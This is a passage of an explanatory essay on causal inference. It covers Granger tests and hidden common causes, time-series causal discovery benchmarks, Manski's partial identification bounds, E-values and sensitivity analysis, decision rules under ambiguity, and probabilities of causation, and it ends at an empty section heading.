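A Granger test compares two regressions that forecast Y, one using only Y's past and the other also using X's past. If the second has a smaller error, by more than chance would explain, X Granger-causes Y. Both regressions include Y's past because X's past might otherwise help only as a stand-in for it. For example, if Y changes slowly and affects X, then X's past contains information about Y's past, and so about its future. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, add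 the condition that X must still improve the forecast when both regressions also use every other available series.

Granger's ideal definition of causation required knowing how all possible variables behave together, with and without X's history, according to Hendry and Teräsvirta's *Clive Granger* (2013). His practical test uses only the variables the analyst has, so adding another can reverse the result. Granger also meant the test to compare forecasts of new data, and was disappointed that people mostly ran it on data they had already used to fit their models. Mises Wire's *Depends on what the word "cause" means*, which is hostile to the whole approach, quotes Granger and his colleague Paul Newbold as saying that "a better term might be temporally related".

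### Two streams and one storm

Suppose rain falls on a range of hills with a stream on each side. Each hour's rain, Z, reaches a gauge on the first stream, X, after one hour and a gauge on the second, Y, after two:

X_t = Z_{t−1} + noise

Y_t = Z_{t−2} + noise

Suppose the rain and both noise terms are Gaussian with variance 1, measured as departures from their averages, and independent from hour to hour. Y's own past doesn't help to forecast Y, so the first regression has an error variance of 2. But X_{t−1} depends on the same rain as Y_t, so the best forecast of Y_t is 0.5X_{t−1}, which reduces the error variance to 1.5. Y's past doesn't help to forecast X. With enough data, Granger's test will therefore indicate that X affects Y and that Y does not affect X, even though damming the first stream would not affect the second.

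If someone had recorded the rain, adding Z_{t−2} to the regression would bring X's coefficient down to 0. A regression with only one lag would leave the coefficient at 0.5, because the last hour's rain has not reached Y yet.

Without a record of the rain, more readings cannot expose the mistake. Consider a rival model in which X varies on its own with variance 2, and

Y_t = 0.5X_{t−1} + noise,

where the noise has variance 1.5. This model gives exactly the same distribution of readings. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem holds even with a known causal order, and here both models agree that X moves first. But raising X by 1 raises the next reading of Y by 0.5 in the rival model and by nothing in the true one. Neuroscientists run into the same problem with recordings of brain activity. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) warns that when a third process drives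 two others, one can appear to cause the other even though manipulating it would change nothing.

### When the order of the records misleads

A barometer falls before a storm, but holding its needle up would not prevent the storm. The drop in air pressure comes before both. People's expectations can also produce a signal that precedes an event without causing it. Traders who read weather forecasts may bid up the price of orange juice days before a frost damages the crop. If a dataset contains prices and past temperatures but no forecasts, the price helps to predict the frost and so Granger-causes it. The traders responded to a forecast that already existed, so nothing acted backwards in time. Butler and colleagues list anticipation as an open problem, especially in living things with internal clocks.

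One check for anticipation is to look for "effects" before the supposed cause. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) followed 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters, recording 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from the companies' accounts. They tested how well changes in the accounts picked out the items that experts said each action directly affects. The score beat its baseline by 0.120 when they used changes after the action, but by only 0.028 when they used changes well before it. But they left out the quarter just before the company reported the action, when anticipation would probably be strongest.

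Readings can also be too far apart to reveal an intermediate cause. Suppose X affects Y an hour later, Y affects W an hour after that, and all three otherwise vary independently from hour to hour. With readings every two hours, X still predicts the next reading of W, but Y appears unconnected to either because it passes on the effect between readings. An analyst would conclude that X affects W without involving Y, even though holding Y fixed would stop the effect.

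Adding up readings over longer periods hides the order in a different way. If X affects Y a day later, six-sevenths of the effect falls in the same week as its cause in weekly totals, and about 99% falls in the same quarter in quarterly totals. The rest, which falls in the next period, might still reveal the direction, but it would be easy to miss in noisy data.

Dates can be wrong or ambiguous too. If a hospital dates a blood test by when the result came back, a cause may appear in the records after its effect. Jonnalagedda and colleagues moved the date of each company's accounts to the start of the quarter they covered. If they had used the end of the quarter, an action and the first change it could produce would have shared a date, and methods that look only for lagged effects would have missed that change. Poor measurements can even make an effect look like a cause. If X causes Y, but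 X changes slowly and its readings are noisy, Y's past may contain information about the true X that X's own readings lack.

Some apparent links between time series involve no causal connection, not even a hidden common cause. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Hendry and Teräsvirta note that a standard test, meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time, finds a connection between unrelated random walks more than 70% of the time. The statistician Udny Yule explained such "nonsense correlations" in 1926, and Granger and Newbold rediscovered them in 1974. Analysts can reduce the problem by studying the changes between readings instead of the readings themselves, but this discards any long-run relationship between the readings.

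### Many series, and chaotic ones

With 20 time series and 10 lags, every reading has 200 possible earlier causes. Butler and colleagues describe how PCMCI, a widely used extension of the PC algorithm, handles this in two stages.

1. For each series, look for past readings that become independent of its present value when others are held constant. Delete them, which leaves a shortlist of likely causes.
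2. Test each possible lagged link again, holding constant the shortlist for the effect and the shortlist for the cause.

The second shortlist matters because most series resemble their own recent past, which can make an old influence look like a new one. All the remaining links point forward in time.

PCMCI assumes faithfulness, stable relationships and no hidden common causes, so given data on the two streams but not the rain, it would wrongly keep the arrow from X to Y. A later version, LPCMCI, allows for hidden common causes. It could rule out an effect of Y on X, but it could not determine whether X affects Y or something hidden affects both.

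Convergent cross mapping is for systems that follow fixed laws with little or no randomness. Butler and colleagues give an example in which X affects Y but Y does not affect X. The current values of X and Y determine the next ones:

next X = 3.9X(1 − X)

next Y = 3.7Y(1 − Y − 0.2X)

If Y goes from 0.2 to 0.5328, the second equation holds only if X was 0.4 at the first of those times. X can therefore be calculated from two values of Y, and the next value of Y can then be calculated too. A perfect forecaster could predict Y from its own past alone, so X's past would add nothing and Granger's test would miss a real effect. Butler and colleagues also warn that a test may wrongly indicate that Y causes X, because Y contains so much information about X.

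Cross mapping relies on the fact that an effect can carry a record of its cause. To test whether X affects Y, it takes each moment, finds other moments when Y's recent history looked similar, and averages the values X had then. If these averages track the actual values of X, and do so better as the data grow, the test indicates that X affects Y. Noise and changing conditions can make the test fail. If X drives Y very strongly, the test indicates effects in both directions even if Y doesn't affect X, and a strong hidden driver can create a false link between two series that don't affect each other.

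### How the methods perform

Rivers provide a rare test on real data, because water flows only downstream. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) contains five years of readings, taken every 15 minutes, from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. The scores below are for groups of five stations in eastern Germany. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a real link above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. For the last column, the researchers removed a station that fed several others, which left a hidden common cause.

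| Method | Random groups | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger test | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Time-series LiNGAM | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Assume the smaller river flows into the larger | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The last rule ignores time, yet it beat PCMCI on both tests. Rivers are hard for these methods partly because rain hits many stations at once and water moves faster when a river is full, so the lag varies. Even these scores are optimistic, since Stein and colleagues reported each method's score at its best settings, which nobody could choose without knowing the answers. *Learning Temporal Causal Structure via Smooth Differentiable Optimization* (2026) adds that when real links are rare, this kind of score can stay high even if many of the links a method reports are false.

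Results on the company data were worse. Discovery methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, while correlating each action with later changes in the accounts scored 0.82. Much of that 0.82 may reflect the fact that some items are affected by more actions than others. A rule that only counted how often experts linked other actions to the same item scored 0.86 without using the companies' data. When Jonnalagedda and colleagues removed this advantage, correlation scored 0.64 and the best discovery method 0.58. Holding constant the other causes the experts had listed lowered one test's score from 0.65 to 0.53. Companies often take several actions in the same quarter, which makes their effects hard to separate. The experts could also be wrong, and they were unanimous on only 95 of the 222 links they labelled direct.

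Simulations show more clearly what time order contributes. In Ferdous and Gani's linear tests, Granger's test and PCMCI each found about 65% of the true links, but 67% of the links from Granger's test were false, compared with 12% for PCMCI. The best method, DYNOTEARS, scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and false links. Its score fell to 0.82 when the researchers rescaled every series to the same variance, which removed the clue in the variances that Reisach and colleagues had found in other simulations. A simple program that used time order for the lagged links, and a random order for variables within the same time step, scored 0.79. After rescaling, DYNOTEARS therefore did only slightly better than a program that relied on little more than time order.

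Real data usually break several assumptions at once. In *CausalCompass*, Yi, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran 11 methods more than 110,000 times on simulated data with problems such as hidden confounders, measurement error and missing values. No method was best in every case, though neural networks usually performed best. Accuracy generally fell as the problems became more severe.

Researchers are now training large models on many time series at once, as Kougioulis, Gkorgkolis and colleagues (2026) do in *Large Causal Models for Temporal Causal Discovery*. This training does not remove the need for assumptions. The model in *Time Series Causal Discovery via Context-Conditioned and Causality-Augmented Pretraining* (2026) still depends on the assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, no effects within a time step and no changes in the causal relationships. *Transformer Is Inherently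 a Causal Learner* (2026) reports that a large forecasting model recovered causal structure only roughly unless it was trained further on similar data.

Better algorithms and more frequent readings could fix many of these errors, especially those about direction, but they would not show whether the first stream affects the second. Readings taken every second would show more precisely that X rises before Y. That order is enough to rule out an effect of Y on X, but we would see it whether X affects Y or rain raises both. To choose between these explanations, someone would have to record the rain, or find a dry day when a landowner opened a sluice on the first stream and see whether the second one rose.

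## What can still be said when hidden causes cannot be ruled out?

Without a record of the rain, the readings from the two streams fit both an effect of 0.5 and no effect at all. An analyst who cannot choose between such models can still find the range of effects that the data and assumptions allow, which is called partial identification. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski published a way to calculate such a range without assuming anything about who got a treatment or why.

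### The range without assumptions

Suppose 40% of patients get a treatment and 70% of them recover, while 50% of the untreated recover. The difference is 0.2, but a hidden confounder could explain some or all of it. In Manski's derivation, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) restates, the recovery rate if everyone were treated has an observed part and an unobserved part:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × q = 0.28 + 0.6q,

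where q is the share of untreated patients who would have recovered with the treatment. Nobody observed q, so it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the rate could be anything from 0.28 to 0.88. If r is the share of treated patients who would have recovered anyway, the rate if no one were treated is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × r = 0.30 + 0.4r,

which lies between 0.30 and 0.70. The average effect therefore lies between 0.28 − 0.70 = −0.42 and 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58.

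For an outcome between 0 and 1, this range always has a width of one. Not knowing q adds the untreated share of the population to the width, not knowing r adds the treated share, and the two shares sum to one. Without any data the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. But every value in the range fits the data, and a range of width one between −1 and 1 always includes zero, so this method can never show whether a treatment helps or harms.

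For the hospital records of the harmful drug, the range is −0.30 to 0.70, which includes both the true effect of −0.15 and the apparent effect of 0.42 in the records.

### Narrowing the range

An analyst can narrow the range by making an assumption about q and r, such as bounded variation, which limits how much the two groups' recovery rates would differ if they had the same treatment. If the rates would differ by at most δ, whether both groups were treated or neither was, the average effect lies between 0.2 − δ and 0.2 + δ. With δ = 0.1, it lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the treatment helps on average. For the hospital records, the same δ would give a badly misleading range of 0.32 to 0.52. The assumption is false there, because only 5% of the untreated patients would have survived the drug, compared with 74% of those who got it.

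An analyst can also assume monotone response, meaning that the treatment never harms anyone. This raises the bottom of the range to zero and leaves the top at 0.58. Another possible assumption is monotone selection, meaning that the treated group would do at least as well as the untreated group if both had the same treatment. Then q is at most 0.7 and r is at least 0.5, so the effect is at most 0.2. In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* (1998), Manski and Pepper used both assumptions to study how schooling affects wages. They assumed that more schooling never lowers a man's wage, and that if all men had the same amount of schooling, whatever that amount was, those who actually stayed in school longer would on average earn at least as much as the others. Combined with a weaker assumption about test scores, which barely narrowed the ranges by itself,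 these assumptions gave fairly narrow ranges.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the assumption that people get whichever treatment suits them better. In the example, this would mean that no patient who failed to recover, treated or untreated, would have recovered under the other option.

| Assumption | Range for the average effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.42 to 0.58 |
| No patient got the worse option | −0.30 to 0.28 |
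| Monotone response | 0 to 0.58 |
| Monotone response and monotone selection | 0 to 0.20 |
| Bounded variation, δ = 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| No difference between the groups (δ = 0) | 0.20 |

### What an instrument adds

An instrument such as a draft lottery splits people at random, so the groups it creates would have the same average outcome if everyone got the same treatment. Each group gives its own range for that average, and the true value must lie in both ranges. In *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), Balke and Pearl invented an example in which a company mails samples of an antacid, PeptAid, to a random 10% of households.

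| | No sample | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Took PeptAid, got an ulcer | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Took PeptAid, no ulcer | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Did not take it, got an ulcer | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Did not take it, no ulcer | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Overall, 50% of users and 26% of non-users got ulcers. If we ignore the mailing, the effect of PeptAid on the ulcer rate could be anywhere from −0.41 to 0.59. Comparing households with and without a sample narrows this range. Data from households without a sample show that the ulcer rate if no one took PeptAid would be between 0.04 and 0.68. Data from those with a sample show that it would be between 0.67 and 0.98, so it must be between 0.67 and 0.68. The same reasoning gives a rate between 0.32 and 0.68 if everyone took PeptAid. The effect is therefore between −0.36 and 0.01.

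Balke and Pearl narrowed this further by considering both rates together. A person might take PeptAid always, never, only with a sample, or only without one. Whether they get an ulcer could depend on taking PeptAid in the same four ways, which makes 16 types of people. Each number in the table is the sum of the shares of certain types. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest average effects among all mixes of types that match the table, which here are −0.23 and −0.15. PeptAid must therefore prevent ulcers on average, although its users get more of them. The average effect doesn't show whether PeptAid caused a particular user's ulcer.

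These are the tightest possible bounds without further assumptions, but *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) shows that measuring other facts about people can narrow them substantially. Sometimes no mix of types fits the data. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) explains that the data then refute the assumptions about the instrument. Suppose 60% of one group take a drug and recover, while 50% of the other group take it and don't recover. Under those assumptions, if everyone took the drug, at least 60% would recover and at least 50% would not, which is impossible.

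The economist Guido Imbens objects in *Instrumental Variables* (2014) that researchers who report only the range leave out useful information. Two datasets can give the same range even though only one shows a clear effect among people whose treatment depended on the instrument. He suggests reporting both the range and that effect. Dominitz and Manski reply that the effect on this subgroup is irrelevant to decisions. That seems too strong, because a government considering a slightly larger draft might want to know the effect on men who serve only if called. But for a policy affecting everyone, the subgroup's effect could be a poor guide.

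### The price of a narrower range

Manski's method works for other kinds of missing data too. In the summer of 2024, a New York Times/Siena College poll called more than 113,000 American voters, and 1,532 (about 1.4%) responded. Among those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculate a conventional margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, which assumes that the people who didn't respond had the same preferences as those who did. Without any assumption about them, Trump's share could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%, and polling more people with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

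If between 30% and 70% of non-respondents preferred Trump, the range for his share narrows to between 30% and 70%. Dominitz and Manski based those limits on a survey showing that partisan voters were evenly split, but that survey had a response rate of 4%. If non-respondents were between 0 and 10 percentage points less favourable to Trump than respondents were, his share was between 44.5% and 54.4%. To find believable limits, pollsters could follow up with some of the people who didn't respond and compare past polls with election results, though past differences between polls and results might not persist.

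Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger. He still favors using believable assumptions, since ignoring believable information is also a mistake. Molinari's review, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range, so that readers can use the narrowest range that rests only on assumptions they believe.

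Recording more facts about people doesn't necessarily make strong assumptions believable, because hidden differences between groups can remain. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that as researchers record more background variables, they should become more confident that these capture any difference between respondents and non-respondents. Manski replies that there is no general reason to expect this, because data can be missing at random given some variables but not given those variables and one more. Adjusting for a collider creates bias in a similar way.

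### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An analyst can also start with a conclusion and calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn it. This is called sensitivity analysis. In the example with recovery rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the conclusion that the treatment helps on average holds if δ is below 0.2.

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a version for matched pairs, in which each treated patient has an untreated partner alike in every measured respect. If nothing hidden affected who got the treatment, each partner was equally likely to be the treated one. Rosenbaum's gamma, Γ, is the largest ratio between the partners' odds of treatment that hidden differences could produce. If Γ is 2, each partner's chance of being the treated one is between 1/3 and 2/3.

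Suppose that in 100 pairs exactly one partner recovered, and that in 70 of these it was the treated one. If the treatment had no effect and Γ were 1, the probability of at least 70 such pairs would be the same as that of at least 70 heads in 100 fair coin flips, about 0.00004. For a higher Γ, the worst case is that the hidden difference always made the partner who was going to recover more likely to be treated. The partner who recovered is then the treated one with probability Γ/(1 + Γ) in each pair, and the probability of at least 70 such pairs is about 0.025 if Γ is 1.5 and about 0.28 if Γ is 2. A hidden factor that doubled the odds of treatment could therefore easily explain the result.

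The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, considers the confounder's links to both treatment and outcome. It extends an argument that Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues made about smoking in 1959. Suppose a confounder is a times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and multiplies the risk of the outcome by b. By itself, it can produce a risk ratio of at most ab/(a + b − 1). The E-value is the value that a and b must both reach to explain away an observed risk ratio RR. Setting a and b equal and solving gives the formula in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*:

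E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If one of the confounder's links were weaker than this, the other would have to be stronger. If a were 2.5, for example, b would have to be at least 6. If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse.

Such a confounder can be present even when the E-value is high. In the hospital records, treated patients were 2.3 times as likely to survive as untreated ones, which gives an E-value of about 4.1. But natural resistance was 15 times as common among the treated, and it completely determined who survived the drug.

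Critics say that researchers often report E-values mechanically. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis examined 87 articles that used them and found that only 34 named a specific confounder that the study had not accounted for. Thirty-three gave an E-value only for the estimate and not for its confidence interval, which ignores the possibility that chance had inflated the estimate. Some researchers also use a fixed E-value as a threshold for causation. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, states that values above 1.25 are generally considered to indicate causal effects. By that standard, a 5% increase in risk would count as causal even if the researchers had failed to measure many confounders.

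In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that people misuse the E-value, but point out that the usual alternative is worse. Of 69 comparison papers from the same journals, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. They add that the E-value's inventors never set cut-offs, because what counts as large depends on the subject and on what the study has already adjusted for. They recommend that researchers name likely confounders, report an E-value for the confidence interval too, and compare both with the strength of known risk factors. They also want journals to require some sensitivity analysis, since researchers may otherwise report E-values only when they are large. This is a good defence of the E-value as a prompt for further argument, but that argument still requires knowledge of the subject. VanderWeele and Mathur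 themselves say that even a large E-value may be little evidence of causation when there are several unmeasured confounders.

### Acting on a range

Suppose an official knows only that a treatment's average effect is between −0.42 and 0.58, and has to decide what share of future patients to treat. The patients will be picked at random. There are three common ways to choose the share.

- **Expected value:** assign a probability to each possibility and choose the option with the best average result.
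- **Maximin:** choose the option with the best worst case.
- **Minimax regret:** for each option, find the most it could fall short of the best choice, and pick the option for which this shortfall, called regret, is smallest.

In the example, each of the three criteria gives a different answer. For the averages below, we assume that every value of q and r between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

| Share treated | Average recovery rate | Worst recovery rate | Largest regret |
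|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | **0.58** | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| No one | 0.50 | **0.30** | 0.58 |
| 58% | 0.55 | 0.29 | **0.24** |

Under minimax regret, the official treats 58% of people because this balances the two possible mistakes. If the effect is 0.58, the official loses 0.58 on each of the 42% who go untreated. If it is −0.42, the official loses 0.42 on each of the 58% who are treated. Either way, the average loss per person is about 0.24.

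Each criterion has a weakness. Expected value depends on the chosen probabilities, which more data of the same kind cannot correct. An official who thought that q was probably about 0.3 and r about 0.5 would treat no one. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove that in a broad class of problems maximin keeps the existing policy whatever the data are. They also show that when the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and these can recommend different policies for the same data. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) concludes that a rule can be best only relative to a criterion. Dominitz and Manski likewise say that decision theory does not rank any of the three criteria above the others.

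If the official could also let doctors keep choosing whom to treat, the records would give that policy's exact recovery rate, 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58, provided that future patients and doctors resemble past ones. That is far better than the worst case of any lottery. In the hospital with the harmful drug, the doctors' choices also saved more patients than treating everyone or no one would have. But treating a randomly chosen 58% of patients would be a randomised experiment, which would reveal the average effect if there were enough patients. All three criteria would then lead to the same choice between treating everyone and treating no one.

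## What stays unknown even after a randomised experiment?

A randomised trial large enough to settle the official's choice would still not show whom the treatment helped, or even how many people it helped. Each patient is in only one group, so the trial shows how often people recover with and without the treatment, but never both outcomes for the same person. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) notes that the statistician Paul Holland named this "the fundamental problem of causal inference" in 1986. Treating someone one month and not the next avoids the problem only if nothing else relevant changes in between.

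### One trial, two explanations

Suppose half the patients in each group of a huge trial recover. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models that give this result. In the first, a hidden coin flip decides whether each patient recovers, and the treatment makes no difference. In the second, patients whose coin lands heads recover only with the treatment, and the rest recover only without it, so the treatment saves half of all patients and harms the other half. If a patient took the treatment and did not recover, the first model implies that she would not have recovered without it either, while the second implies that she would have. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem implies that experimental results typically fit models that disagree in this way about what would have happened under a different treatment.

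Tian and Pearl (2013; first published in 2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities that a trial leaves open. For a treatment and recovery, they are:

- **Probability of necessity:** among people who took the treatment and recovered, the share who would not have recovered without it.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** among people who went without and did not recover, the share who would have recovered with it.
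- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency:** among everyone, the share who would recover with the treatment and not without it.

The last of these is the share of people the treatment would save. Let p be the recovery rate with the treatment and q the rate without it. The share saved minus the share harmed must equal p − q, so the share saved is at least p − q. Everyone saved recovers with the treatment, so the share is at most p. None of them recovers without it, so the share is also at most 1 − q. Therefore

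max(0, p − q) ≤ share saved ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

With p = q = 0.5, the range is 0 to 0.5, and a larger trial would not narrow it.

If the treatment harms no one, an assumption called monotone response, the share saved is exactly p − q, which is zero in this example. A trial can refute this assumption if p is below q, but it cannot confirm it. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives the example of the probability that physical activity causes diabetes. No trial can measure this probability, but a researcher may have good reasons to set it to zero.

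### What people's own choices add

Passive observation can supply some of the information the trial lacks. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) shows how, using an argument that also works for this example. Suppose people from the same population choose for themselves whether to take the treatment, and all of them recover. Half the population would fail to recover if everyone took it, and these must all be people who avoided it, since everyone who chose it recovered. Half would fail to recover if no one took it, and these must all be people who chose it. The treatment therefore saves half the population and harms the other half.

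Suppose instead that half choose the treatment and none of them recover, while everyone who avoids it recovers. The share saved is zero, because none of those who chose the treatment recovered and the rest recovered without it. Because p = q, the share harmed is also zero.

Less extreme records narrow the range but don't reduce it to a single value. If r is the recovery rate when people choose freely, Tian and Pearl prove that the share saved is also at least r − q and at least p − r. With r = 0.6, the treatment must save at least 10% of people. The records are informative here because of confounding, which usually makes observational data less useful.

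The argument assumes that the trial and the records cover the same population, and that a treatment works the same way whether someone chooses it or a researcher assigns it. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on these assumptions, because taking part in a trial changes people's expectations and trials only recruit people who meet strict health criteria.

### Would the untreated patients have lived?

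In the hospital with the harmful drug, 4,830 of the 10,000 patients went without it and died. The drug would have saved only the 105 of them who had natural resistance, or about 2%. Another 2,270 patients survived without the drug, and it would have killed 2,025 of them, or 89%.

Those figures come from the full model, which nobody at the hospital has. A trial would show that 2,500 patients survive if everyone takes the drug, and the records show that 2,150 of them got it from their doctors. The other 350 must be among the untreated. If they all died without the drug, it would have saved 350 of the 4,830, or 7.2%. If they all survived without it, the drug would have saved none. The trial and the records therefore put the probability of sufficiency between 0 and 7.2%.

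Other counterfactuals have exact answers. The trial would show that 4,000 patients survive if no one takes the drug. The records show that 2,270 untreated patients survived, so the other 1,730 must be among the 2,900 whom the doctors treated. Without the drug, 60% of the treated patients would have survived, compared with the 74% who did. Shpitser and Pearl worked out which counterfactuals an analyst can calculate from experiments, given the causal diagram.

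### Proof in court

A court deciding whether a drug injured someone needs the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the person would not have been injured without the drug. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates the problem with a woman who took an aspirin and lost her headache. In a trial, 30% of people recovered with aspirin and 12% without. At most 12% would have recovered either way, so at least 18% recovered because of the aspirin. The probability that aspirin cured her is therefore somewhere between 18/30, or 0.6, and 1.

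In general, without confounding, the lower limit on the probability of causation is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two rates. Courts have often required a ratio above 2, which does make causation more likely than not, but a ratio below 2 doesn't rule that out. For a rare disease and a ratio of 1.5, the probability could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Knowing more about the mechanism can narrow the limits. In one version of the aspirin example, measuring a variable through which the whole effect passes lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.76.

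Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit in which the records seem to settle whether a drug killed a patient who took it. In a trial, the drug raises the death rate from 14 to 16 per 1,000, which puts the lower limit on the probability that it caused a treated patient's death at only 0.125. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug, and the death rate is 2 per 1,000 among users and 28 per 1,000 among non-users. The non-users' deaths therefore amount to 14 per 1,000 of the whole population. This equals the trial's death rate without the drug, so these are all the deaths that would occur if nobody took it. No user would have died without the drug, so it must have killed every user who died.

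This certainty depends on an exact match between two estimates. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 per 1,000 instead of 14, the lower limit would have fallen from 1 to 0.

### Whom should a doctor treat?

Mueller and Pearl also describe a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease whose results are identical for men and women in a trial but differ between them in the records.

| | Survival if all take it | Survival if none take it | Survival of the 70% who choose it | Survival of the 30% who avoid it |
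|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49% | 21% | 27% | 70% |
| Men | 49% | 21% | 70% | 70% |

Men who choose the drug and survive make up 49% of all men (0.7 × 0.7), the same share that would survive if all men took it. So no man who avoids the drug would survive with it. By the same reasoning, no man who chooses it would survive without it. The drug would therefore save 49% of men and kill 21%. By the same bounds, it would save 28% of women and kill none. Mueller and Pearl conclude that women should take it without hesitation, but that men face a difficult decision.

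*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) calls this approach "dangerously misguided". A man who knows nothing else about himself has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and 21% without it, so he should take it. If doctors gave each death the drug causes three times the weight of each death it prevents, they would withhold it from men, and more than half of those who could have survived would die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) argues more generally that when the outcome is death, policies based on counterfactual harm usually lead to more deaths.

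I think Dawid and Senn are right about the treatment decision, but the hidden split between men the drug saves and men it kills is a good reason to look for a way to tell them apart. An easy way in this example is to ask each man whether he wants the drug. Following his answer would raise survival to 70%. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's assumptions, an analysis that uses only the results of possible experiments reaches the same conclusion about harm from the same data.

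### Are these questions meaningful?

In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid argued that claims about the pair of a person's outcomes with and without treatment are metaphysical, because nobody can ever observe both. Dawid and Senn add that a definite answer to "would he have recovered?" makes sense only if the future is fully determined. If recovery depends partly on chance after the treatment, there may be no fact about what would have happened. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he separates counterfactuals from hypotheticals, which are questions about doing in Pearl's sense and are enough for choosing what to do.

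*A First Course in Causal Inference* replies that Dawid is right about the pair of outcomes but wrong about each outcome separately, because a trial can refute a claim about how many people would recover with the treatment. It also says that data cannot refute any claim about the pair, which is slightly too strong. For example, a trial in which half of each group recovers refutes the claim that the treatment saves 60% of people.

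The objection is also hard to maintain in court, where the question is about something that has already happened. Dawid and his co-authors concede in *The Probability of Causation* that there is currently no alternative to potential outcomes for such questions. As a compromise, Beckers (2025) defines probabilities for counterfactuals in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* without the assumptions in Pearl's account that Dawid considers unwarranted. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) keeps counterfactuals but splits each model into a part that experiments can usually test and an assumption, untestable by experiment, about the pair of potential outcomes. Readers can then see how much of an answer comes from the assumption.

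### What richer experiments can reach

Most trials don't record what patients would have chosen. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2024) studies experiments in which the researcher observes each measured variable's natural value before setting it. In a drug trial, this could mean asking people whether they want the drug before assigning it at random. This shows how the drug affects those who wanted it and those who didn't.

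Two variables in a known order have four possible causal structures, because the first may or may not cause the second, and the two may or may not share a hidden common cause. Passive observation separates these structures into only two groups, but observing the variables and then setting them can tell all four apart. With more variables, even this method cannot detect some differences, such as whether an effect passes through an unmeasured variable. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that simpler experiments can distinguish just as many structures if researchers run them on every combination of variables. Researchers need to set each variable to only one value, for example by making people stop smoking but never making them start.

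Two structures are distinguishable here if one can produce some data that the other cannot, though some datasets may still not show which structure produced them. In the model where the treatment saves half the patients and harms half, asking patients what they want reveals nothing, because their preferences are unrelated to the coin. The results are the same as if the treatment did nothing.

Splitting an effect into direct and indirect parts raises a similar problem. Suppose women apply for a job with less experience than men because earlier employers turned them down. To measure direct discrimination, we need to know how often women would get the job if the recruiter treated them as men but their experience stayed the same. This requires gender to take two values at once, female for its effect on experience and male for its effect on the recruiter. Some statisticians therefore say no physical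 experiment can observe such outcomes. Analysts often calculate them by assuming that the hidden influences on different variables are independent, but *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that this assumption is untestable.

An experimenter can sometimes send different values of a cause along different causal paths. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls this counterfactual randomisation. For example, a researcher could put a man's name on a woman's job application and leave her work history unchanged. Over many applications, this would measure the average direct effect of gender on the recruiter's decision, but it would not show whether a particular woman, rejected under her own name, would have got the job under a man's name.

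Knowledge of the mechanism can sometimes let us estimate what would have happened to a particular person without the treatment. Suppose that average blood pressure is 150 without a drug and 135 with it, and that a treated patient has 140. If whatever puts her 5 points above average would do so with or without the drug, she would have had 155 without it. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict physical events, shows that this kind of calculation is approximately right for smooth motion if actions and disturbances act separately. The calculation can fail when objects come into contact.

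### Taking the result somewhere else

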